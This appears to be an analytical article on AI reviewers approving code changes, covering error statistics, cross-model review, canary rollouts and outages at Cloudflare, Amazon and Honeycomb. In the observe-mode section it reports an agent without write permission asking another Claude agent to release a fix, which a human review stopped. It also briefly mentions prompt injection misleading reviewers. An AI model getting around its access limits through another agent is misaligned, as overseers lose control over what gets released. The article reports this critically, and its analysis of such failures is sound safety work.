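Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. Both figures cover all merged changes, so they don't measure how those merged without human approval performed.

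If low-risk changes make up a growing share of merges, the overall revert rate could fall even as those changes become more likely to be reverted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 changes merged in June. Engineers reverted 0.5% of the 200 low-risk changes and 3% of the other 800, or 25 changes in all (2.5%). In September, 2,400 changes merged, 1,800 of them low-risk. If the low-risk revert rate doubled to 1% and the other rate stayed at 3%, engineers reverted 36 changes (1.5%), so the overall rate fell by 40%.

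The number of reverts may have risen too. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by 40%, engineers reverted 20% more changes in September than in June. Newer models may also have written better code during those months, which would lower the revert rate regardless of how the team reviewed it.

Revert rates for each tier would be more informative, though they would still partly reflect the classifier's choice of easy changes, as at Meta and Vercel.

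### How an AI reviewer earns trust

New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in observe mode, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy security chief. In this mode they only post comments, which people have to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. Once a reviewer can approve changes, the company logs the reasons for every approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton doesn't say how many of the malicious changes the reviewers caught.

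Checking a larger share of the riskier changes helps find faults, but the sample then overstates the overall error rate. Suppose 1,000 automatic approvals include 100 riskier changes, of which 5% are faulty, and 900 others, of which 0.5% are faulty. If people check 50 from each group, they will find faults in about 2.75% of the sample, nearly three times the true rate of 0.95%. The company has to weight the two groups by their real sizes before comparing the result with a limit.

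The Claude Code team also tests its reviewer on past failures. It collects changes that caused incidents or that engineers reverted, and people who know the code confirm each bug and its location. The reviewer runs on this collection every day. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the reviewer's score rises.

A small rise in the score may be luck. If the collection held 100 bugs and the reviewer found a third of them, the score would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Comparing the old and new versions bug by bug reduces the uncertainty, but one or two extra catches would still be weak evidence of improvement.

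Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, its chat service. These bugs are hard to find, because each got past the checks in place at the time.

Human reviewers do better on a broader set of bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. The best agent's top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. A team that replaced its reviewers with this agent would therefore catch many bugs they had missed, but would miss about a fifth of the bugs they used to catch. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where confirming a bug more often depended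 on knowledge of the project.

The Claude Code team checks for false alarms by recording whether people fixed each finding, called it wrong, said the behaviour was intentional or judged it harmless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure probably understates false alarms, since engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

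Observe mode also has to cover how an agent behaves after its model changes. After one upgrade, an agent that diagnosed incidents but had no permission to write code messaged another Claude agent and asked it to release the fix. A human review stopped the release. Clinton concludes that an agent's access, including its access to other agents, should be limited, because instructions alone aren't enough. If a classifier had rated the fix low-risk, it might have been released without human review.

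### A change with more than fifty rounds of review

One change to an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. The team traced the history of the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. When an agent writes the code, even minor comments create a lot of work, because the agent acts on all of them and each new version triggers another review.

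The team now has the reviewer stop after three rounds of review and ask the author to rethink the change, paddo reports.

| Measure, internal changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five rounds or more | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

Fewer rounds are an improvement only if the reviewer still finds as many bugs, since a reviewer that found nothing would pass every change at once. The team therefore tracks the share of known bugs the reviewer finds. The long night also shows that a single clean review proves little. If each pass finds 40% of the remaining bugs, a change that starts with ten would still have six after the first pass and about two after the third. A low-risk change that passes the first time could still contain faults that another pass by the same reviewer would have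 found.

The team also says it lacks a circuit breaker, a control that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. For now, the author and an engineer on a weekly on-call rotation watch the dashboards and respond to problems.

### Claude Ship

When Anthropic launched Code Review, the commercial version of its AI reviewer, in March 2026, it told customers that approval was "still a human call", as ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports. In November it released Claude Ship, which can approve changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts:

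- Code Review searches for bugs.
- PR Steward repairs failed CI checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to comments, but cannot approve or merge.
- Claude Approvals, in beta like PR Steward, applies a policy that the team writes and stores in the repository.

With GitHub's automatic merging turned on and a permissive enough policy, a change can merge without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic recommends starting with approvals in observe-only mode, in one repository, with a monthly spending limit. Once a team trusts the results, it can make Claude's approval a condition for merging. Anthropic also warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports. Anthropic's guidance on AI in code review recommends requiring a code owner's approval,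 which keeps a person involved wherever a file has a listed owner. The policy file most needs an owner, because an edit that loosened the policy could let many later changes merge without human approval.

Anthropic gives an easy example from its own work. A customer had misread a page of documentation, and a product manager asked an agent whether a fix was under way. The agent wrote the correction, Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer approved it, and the change merged that evening.

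Anthropic charges by the amount of text its models process, so it earns more when customers use Claude to review more changes, or to review them more often or in more depth. A policy that relies on Claude's review costs money even in observe-only mode. In March a review cost $15 to $25, so reviewing Vercel's 400 weekly changes would cost $6,000 to $10,000 a week. Vercel pays about $51 a week for its classifier, which labels risk but doesn't search for bugs.

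Eligible enterprise customers can claim at least $10,000 in credits, which expire after 30 days. A team that merges 60 changes a week would merge about 260 in that time, but it needs 299 without a fault to rule out a 1% fault rate. The expiry date therefore encourages teams to run too short a trial.

### The same model as author and reviewer

In the process that Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe, Claude writes most of the code, searches it for bugs, votes on the findings and checks security. But paddo objects that if Claude tends to overlook some kind of fault, five copies of Claude will overlook it too. Osmani had raised the same concern in *Agentic Code Review* about chains of AI models.

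The vote can't correct this, because voters can only discard findings, not add bugs that the searching agents missed. Voting should reduce false alarms, but by less than the number of voters suggests. If five voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far real models fall between these extremes, on judgements about text and not code. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent judges:

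effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more would barely help, since at this correlation even a very large panel is equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were unrelated.

paddo ran Grok, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex on changes that Claude had already reviewed, to see what a second company's model adds. Over five weeks, 29 of the 51 second reviews found at least one serious bug. One bug made the code count a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files.

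The log has several weaknesses, most of which paddo acknowledges. Claude reviewed at medium effort, some edits arrived between the two reviews, and a small model extracted the counts, which were only spot-checked. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Claude decided which of the second models' findings were wrong, and rejected about a quarter. The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have caught some of the same bugs, as the change with 50 rounds suggests.

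*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, wrote 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, containing 150 planted errors. One Claude review, in a new session, found 56 of them. Adding another Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

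The apparent benefit of adding a second company's model may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, while the two other Claude reviews found only 37 and 29. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining gap could be chance. On the code samples alone, Claude's reviews scored higher than GPT-5.4's. Song also lists serious flaws in the data, including Claude records that nobody can check against the original output.

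A second model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 116 programming problems, and another reviewed each solution without running it and wrote the final version. The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both now superseded.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% |
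| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13. A reviewer that only comments can't break code itself, but an agent that follows every comment can break it by acting on wrong ones. A team that adds a second model therefore needs a way to reject wrong findings before the author acts on them.

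### Shared errors across companies

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Song notes that on one set of benchmarks, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If there are three wrong answers to choose from, chance alone would give 33%. In Song's own experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors. They would have found about 96 if their misses had been unrelated.

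Using several review agents together catches more security flaws than using one, but some still get through. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes that had each introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6 alone missed 58 of them, while all the agents together, with models from five companies, missed 23. Part of that improvement would come from the extra reviews even if one company's model did them all.

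People may differ from AI reviewers in the kinds of bug they catch more than AI reviewers differ from one another. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to search 20 codebases and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. The models reported similar kinds of bug, and most were real. But local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some supported kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A team that removes the human reviewer may therefore stop catching the faults its users would have noticed.

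### Whether narrow reviewers see differently

Anthropic replies that each of its reviewers has a different, narrow focus and its own background information, including past incidents. Clinton writes that such reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots".

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) provides some evidence that specialised checking agents tend to find different bugs. The correlation between their findings was only 0.05 to 0.25. Together, the agents caught 76.1% of bugs, but they had a false positive rate of 50%.

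However, agents that look for different things should have a low correlation. A security agent and a performance agent will flag different lines even if they run on the same model. The blind-spot objection depends on whether the security agent finds security faults that the model missed when it wrote the code. Suppose Claude doesn't recognise that a payment can succeed after the request for it has timed out. A Claude reviewer that looks only at payments will read that code more closely, but may still see nothing wrong with the refund.

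Song's data are closer to a test, but only of fresh sessions, not of narrow instructions. Two Claude reviews in separate fresh sessions shared 52% of the errors that either found. The overlap was 60% between a review in a fresh session and one in the session that had produced the text, and 46% between Claude's and GPT-5.4's reviews. Removing the original conversation therefore made no visible difference to which errors Claude found, while changing the model made some difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies AI judges of text, reports that varying the prompt style or model family did not eliminate shared errors.

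Splitting the work among several agents also helped little in the Yang benchmark, improving bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Detection improved by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost when a single agent was instructed to explore the codebase more.

Narrow reviewers probably cover more kinds of fault than one general reviewer, but Clinton's claim that they share no blind spots is too strong for agents built on one model. The same is true of prompt injection, since wording that misleads one Claude reviewer is more likely than average to mislead the next. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by testing its reviewers on bugs it has already collected from past incidents. It could add another company's model in one test and an extra Claude reviewer at the same cost in another, then compare how many more bugs each addition catches. It has little commercial reason to publish the result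 if the competitor's model catches more.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole codebase

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and that the team thinks nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand part of the code asks Claude to write an explanation, which takes a few minutes and reflects the current code, whereas documentation written by people often goes out of date. The team works in open channels, where anyone can see what others are building, and holds whoever merges a change responsible for it.

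Hardly anyone has ever understood the whole of a large program, and no engineer at Google could know all two billion lines of its code. But at companies like Google, at least one person understood each part, usually because they had written or reviewed it. When an agent writes a low-risk change and software approves it, there may be no such person. The engineer who merged it is responsible for it but may know it only from Claude's summary.

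Asking Claude to explain the code solves part of this problem. Claude can describe what the code does, but the code may not show why the team made a decision or which alternatives it rejected. Claude also wrote the code, so if it misunderstood how refunds work, its explanation may repeat the mistake, much as tests written by the model that made a mistake tend to confirm it. An engineer must still know enough to ask the right question, which is hardest during an incident, when nobody yet knows which part has failed.

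The team's measures would not easily reveal this drawback, because revert and incident rates don't show how long repairs take. Comparing repair times for code with and without human review would test the team's view directly.

A team at Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring tools, did the opposite and added more review, after considering leaving its reviews alone or cutting them back. People still review the code before it merges, and they now also review the agent's plan and prompt. A plan is shorter than the code it produces and shows what the author intended, and colleagues see it while it is still easy to change direction. This takes more of the reviewing time that Anthropic is trying to save.

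## Staged rollouts and outages at Cloudflare, Amazon and Honeycomb

Meta, Vercel and Anthropic rely on the release process to limit the harm from faults that their checks miss. Staged rollouts catch crashes well but rarely catch some other kinds of fault. A company that lets changes skip review because it has a good rollout system therefore needs to know which faults that system can detect.

### From a switched-off flag to every user

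Suppose an agent rewrites the code that estimates delivery dates in an online shop. The new code merges behind a feature flag that is off, so customers still get the old estimates. The team turns the flag on for the shop's employees first, because they can report odd results and the shop loses few sales if the estimates fail.

Software then turns the flag on for a random 1% of customers, called the canary group. Another random 1% keep the old code as the control group. The software compares errors, loading times and completed orders in the two groups. If the canary group does about as well as the control group, the release widens to 10% of customers, then 50%, then everyone, with another comparison at each stage. If the canary group does worse, the software turns the flag off without waiting for a person.

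The shop needs a control group because error rates vary during the day. If it compared the canary with the previous hour instead, it might blame the new code for errors that an evening rush had caused.

Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up other companies' websites, releases its software in a similar way, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). A new version first handles employees' traffic, then traffic from a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team that owns a service has to define the measurements that indicate failure, the rollout stages and the response if a stage fails. Some teams wait longer between stages, while others set tight limits on errors and accept more false alarms.

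### How long a canary takes to detect a fault

Suppose 0.1% of requests to the shop normally fail, and the new code doubles this to 0.2%. The canary and the control each get 10 requests a second. The number of requests that each group needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the normal error rate and p₂ is the rate with the fault. The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, so the test wrongly finds a difference in 5% of harmless releases. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a fault of this size 80% of the time. Each group needs about 23,500 requests, which take 39 minutes to collect.

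| Error rate with the fault (normally 0.1%) | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 46 hours |

After 39 minutes, customers served by the canary have had about 47 failed requests instead of 24. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a second, releasing the new code to everyone at once would have caused the same number of extra failures in the first 24 seconds.

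The test still misses a fifth of faults this size, which then reach the next stage. With 10% of customers in each group, the same test takes only four minutes, so the second stage will probably catch most of the faults the first one missed.

False alarms limit how sensitive a canary can be. At 95% confidence, 5% of harmless releases would show a false difference on any one measurement. The canary would look worse than the control in half of those cases, so about 2.5% of harmless releases would be reversed. With ten unrelated measurements, 22% would be reversed. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would cut that to about 0.5%, but detecting the doubled error rate would then take 85 minutes.

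Long tests work poorly when agents produce many changes. If 70 changes merge in an eight-hour day, one arrives every seven minutes, so a single 39-minute test covers five or six of them. If the test fails, the software can reverse the whole batch, but somebody then has to find the change at fault. Putting each change behind its own flag avoids this but creates many more flags to manage.

### Faults that a canary misses

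Rare failures are hard to detect because they barely change the average error rate. If the new code breaks every order to one small country, and those orders are 1 in 10,000 requests, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. The canary would need nearly two days to detect that. The canary may also include no affected customers. If one customer in 1,000 has an unusual account setting, a canary of 200 customers has an 82% chance of including none of them.

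Services with little traffic have the same problem with every fault. A canary would need about 33 days to detect a doubled error rate in an internal tool that gets one request a minute, split evenly between the two groups. Internal tools are often the first choice for automatic merging because a failure there affects few people, but having few users also means a canary gives them little protection.

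A security hole may improve a canary's measurements. If an agent deletes the check that a customer is allowed to open an order, requests that used to fail now succeed, the canary's error rate falls, and the rollout software releases the change to everyone.

Corrupted data can also go unnoticed. If the new code saves delivery addresses without the flat number, every page still works, and the shop finds out when parcels come back. Turning the flag off stops further damage but doesn't repair the addresses already saved.

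A canary gives almost no protection against irreversible database changes, because the canary and control groups usually share one database. If a change deletes a column that the old code still reads, the old code fails for everyone at once, and restoring the previous version of the code doesn't help. Careful teams first release code that no longer uses the column and delete the column weeks later. Even then, a person should approve the deletion, because switching off the change won't restore the data.

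### Cloudflare: changes that bypassed the stages

Cloudflare already used staged rollouts for its software when two changes broke much of its network in late 2025. Both changes went out through systems that sent settings and data files to every machine within seconds or minutes.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the first outage to a routine change to database permissions. Every few minutes, a database query produced a file listing the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. After the change, the query also returned duplicate entries, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that handles customers' traffic had a limit of 200 traits, well above the 60 or so it normally used. The new file exceeded this limit, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the file. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 on 18 November, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

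Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. But the file that the database produced went to the whole network, so the gradual rollout did not limit the damage. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the cluster it ran on, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

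The second outage, on 5 December, came from an attempt to protect customers against a newly disclosed security flaw. Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger limit on the data Cloudflare's firewall inspects when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the new limit (Cloudflare, 2025). They turned the tool off through a settings system that updates every server within seconds, which triggered a bug in the older version of the traffic software. Requests failed for customers who used that version with a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare serves.

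Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later, and the reversal took a minute to reach the network. If Cloudflare had instead sent the change to 1% of its traffic, with the same proportion of vulnerable customers, and software had reversed it after three minutes, the outage would have done about 1/800 of the damage. A canary of only employees' traffic might have missed the fault, which occurred only with that particular combination of settings.

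Cloudflare doesn't attribute either outage to AI-written code. The bug behind the second had been in the code for many years, so a person almost certainly wrote it. The outages are still relevant to automatic merging because the changes that triggered them looked harmless. One made existing database access explicit, and the other turned off a tool that customers never used. PagerDuty places configuration changes at the low-risk end of its categories, and a classifier that read only the edited lines could easily have rated both changes low-risk too.

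### What "Code Orange: Fail Small" changed

After the second outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network while it improved its safeguards, then gave the repair programme priority over other work. By spring 2026, it had finished the parts that it says would have prevented both outages.

Most internal configuration changes now go through the same stages as software. A new system, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, watches the measurements and automatically reverses the change if they get worse. Teams can add any kind of setting or data file to Snapstone once they recognise it as dangerous, so one that nobody has recognised as dangerous may still bypass it.

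Cloudflare also changed its services to keep using the last working configuration file if they can't read a new one. If there is no working file, a service either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. This keeps the service running even when a canary misses a fault in the new file.

Cloudflare now runs some services as separate copies for different groups of customers. Each update to Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, goes to the free customers' copy first. Cloudflare updated Workers more than 50 times in one week, with some rollouts overlapping. It also set up backup ways for engineers to reach 18 important internal services, because its own security systems had slowed repairs in both outages.

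The last part of the programme is a set of mandatory engineering rules, which AI reviewers check on every change. If a change appears to break a rule, people have to review it further. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers that approve clean code and block changes with serious faults. Cloudflare believes its rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages at review. But it wrote some of those rules in response to the outages, so this doesn't show how well they will catch new kinds of mistakes. Reviewing the December change alone would also have missed the old bug, because nobody was editing that line.

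### Amazon: what the press reported and what the company disputes

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the longest, on 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see their accounts and product prices for about six hours. Roytburg relies partly on the *Financial Times*, which had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and the second did not.

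Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* repeats a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level Amazon engineers would need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers, during which each change needs two reviews and better documentation. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called these practices temporary and promised more durable automated safeguards.

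Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the mistake spread further than it should have. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

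Parts of the two accounts can both be true. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. The reported reset applies to important systems however their code was written, so Amazon could have imposed it without any rule aimed at AI users. The accounts directly contradict each other on the sign-off rule, and the published evidence doesn't settle which is right. Amazon sells AI coding tools and has a reason to play down their part, and its claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own account of the bad advice.

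None of these reports says that the faulty changes merged without human review. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly nevertheless attributes the outages to AI-assisted code released without proper checks, and suggests that a human reviewer might have caught the problem. Amazon says a person made the mistake. The case is therefore weak evidence about automatic merging, though it shows how a large company responds to a series of failures.

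An earlier disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more relevant to unsupervised agents. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes that led to a 13-hour disruption in December 2025. Amazon says the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and blames misconfigured access controls. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the failures were "small but entirely foreseeable", The Stack reports. Amazon denies that there was a second such event, but confirmed that it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to the live system.

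### Rules about AI use and rules about systems

After a failure, a company can tighten its rules for changes that involve AI or for systems where a fault does the most damage. A rule about AI use depends on knowing which changes involve it, and companies often don't. When Honeycomb measured its own AI use, its records attributed no code to AI for one of its heaviest Claude Code users, because the engineer had turned off the label that the tool adds. A rule for labelled changes would also give engineers a reason to remove the label.

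A rule about particular systems is easier to enforce, because software can detect which files a change touches. It also covers human mistakes, such as the Amazon engineer's. However, reviewers must spend time on every change to those systems, including the harmless ones, and suddenly requiring two reviews may lead to more quick approvals.

A temporary rule also needs a test for when it can end. If a group of systems normally had one serious incident a month, it would go 90 days without one by luck only 5% of the time, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence of improvement. That chance would be 22% if incidents were normally half as frequent. The extra reviews also slow down merging, and fewer changes cause fewer incidents even if each change is as risky as before. A company should therefore compare incidents per change, not just the number of incidents, before it loosens the rule.

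### Honeycomb: more changes and more incidents

Honeycomb's founders asked staff in August 2025 to double their productivity within a year. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges to its main codebase on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The average weekday in June had 41.9 merges. Peak merges have held steady since April (Fong-Jones and Murphey, 2026).

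Incidents increased too.

| Period | Incidents in the quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

In the first half of 2026, Honeycomb had 2.3 times as many incidents and about 2.5 times as many merges as in an average half of 2024, so the failure rate per change hardly changed. If 3% of changes fail, 30 merges a day cause about one failure a day, and 74 cause more than two. To have no more failures at 74 merges a day than at 30, Honeycomb would have to cut the failure rate to about 1.2%.

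The work of responding can increase faster than the number of incidents, because incidents overlap. If each takes three hours to resolve and they start at random times, two would overlap about once every two quarters at 18.5 incidents a quarter. At 53 incidents, there would be about four overlaps a quarter, eight times as many. Honeycomb reports strain on the teams that respond to incidents.

Incidents rose by 66% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while merges stayed roughly flat after adjusting for weeks when the company paused merging and for a burst of work in January. If the underlying incident rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The rise may have come from faults that took months to cause an incident. The codebase had also doubled in size since the end of 2024, so there was more code to fail and engineers knew less of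 it. Honeycomb's data can't separate these explanations.

Faros AI reports a much worse trend in a larger sample, 22,000 developers according to Osmani. By O'Reilly's summary, it found more than three times as many incidents per merged change at high AI use as at low. If that held at a company that also merged 2.5 times as many changes, incidents would rise more than sevenfold. The teams that used AI heavily may have differed in other ways, and Honeycomb's flat rate shows that the increase isn't inevitable.

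Honeycomb aims to make each failure easy to contain, rather than to keep the number of incidents flat. It uses feature flags, releases changes in scheduled batches, gives people and agents only the access they need, and isolates components so that one failure doesn't bring down the others. For total damage to stay at its 2024 level, the average incident in the second quarter would have had to do about a third as much harm. Honeycomb's main evidence that harm is under control is the absence of any spectacular failure caused by AI. Two quarters without one would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 a quarter, so the longer record matters more. Honeycomb also sells monitoring software, and it credits monitoring as one of the practices that help.

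When Honeycomb published these figures, people still reviewed every change, including those from an agent that writes code unsupervised. Merged changes from that agent rose from 3 in April to 70 in June. Before it allows automatic approval, Honeycomb wants safeguards such as written rules that an AI reviewer can check, fast tests, and monitoring that traces a failure back to the change that caused it. Honeycomb wanted AI to be reviewing and merging at least 25% of changes without a person by the end of 2026, with fewer than 3% of changes causing a failure, though it called these goals an initial guess. It already needed to change course on a separate goal of keeping incident handling sustainable.

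Merge counts are a poor target. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls throughput measures such as the number of code changes deeply flawed, though Amazon finds they currently correlate well with the results it cares about. A team that has to merge a certain share of changes automatically can reach its target by splitting its work into more changes, which raises the number of rollouts without making any of them safer.

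### Which limits a rollout system can relax

A good rollout system lowers the damage term in the expected-harm formula, but only for faults that show up in its measurements and that rolling back fixes. It can therefore replace only some of the limits on which changes qualify for merging without review.

| Limit on automatic merging | Can a good rollout relax it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Partly | A crash shows up however long the change is, but its cause is harder to find |
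| Refactorings in busy services | Yes | The canary and control should behave identically, so a clear difference suggests a fault |
| New features behind a flag | Yes, if the flag opens in stages | Few users meet a fault, and turning the flag off removes it |
| Configuration | Only if it goes through the same stages | Cloudflare's outages spread through systems that bypassed them |
| Services with little traffic | No | The canary gets too few requests |
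| Logins, permissions and secrets | No | A security hole may cause no errors |
| Payments and stored data | No | Wrong values look normal, and reversal doesn't correct them |
| Deleting or restructuring data | No | The old version may no longer work |
| The rollout system, monitoring and off switches | No | A fault there can disable the protection |
| Changes that legally need a second person | No | A rollout doesn't approve anything |

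The limit on changes to the rollout system itself is easy to overlook. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used an emergency off switch on a kind of rule they had never used it on, although they had used the switch many times before. An organisation that lets agents merge changes to its rollout rules or alert thresholds risks losing the safeguard that justified merging without review.

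Refactorings gain the most from staged rollouts, and a shadow rollout can protect them further. The system sends copies of real requests to both the old and new versions, shows users only the old version's answers, and compares the two. An exact comparison can reveal a single wrong delivery date, which wouldn't show up in an error rate. Code that charges cards or sends emails needs care, because the copied request must not charge the card or send the email again.

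Even a perfect canary release misses faults that don't cause errors or slow pages. Suppose 100 faults get past the tests, and 70 of them cause one or the other. A canary that catches 90% of those 70 leaves 37 faults in total, and one that catches all 70 still leaves 30. Human reviewers do the most good by looking for those 30.

An O'Reilly article suggests three questions for finding changes that need a full review. Does the change directly control access, money or the integrity of data? Could a bug stop the service for more than 15 minutes? Can the team reverse the change without manual work? The article says a yes to any of them usually means full review, but for the third question it must mean a no, since easy reversal is a reason for less scrutiny. A team that copied the rule into its merge software as written would send easily reversed changes to a person and could let an irreversible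 one through without review.
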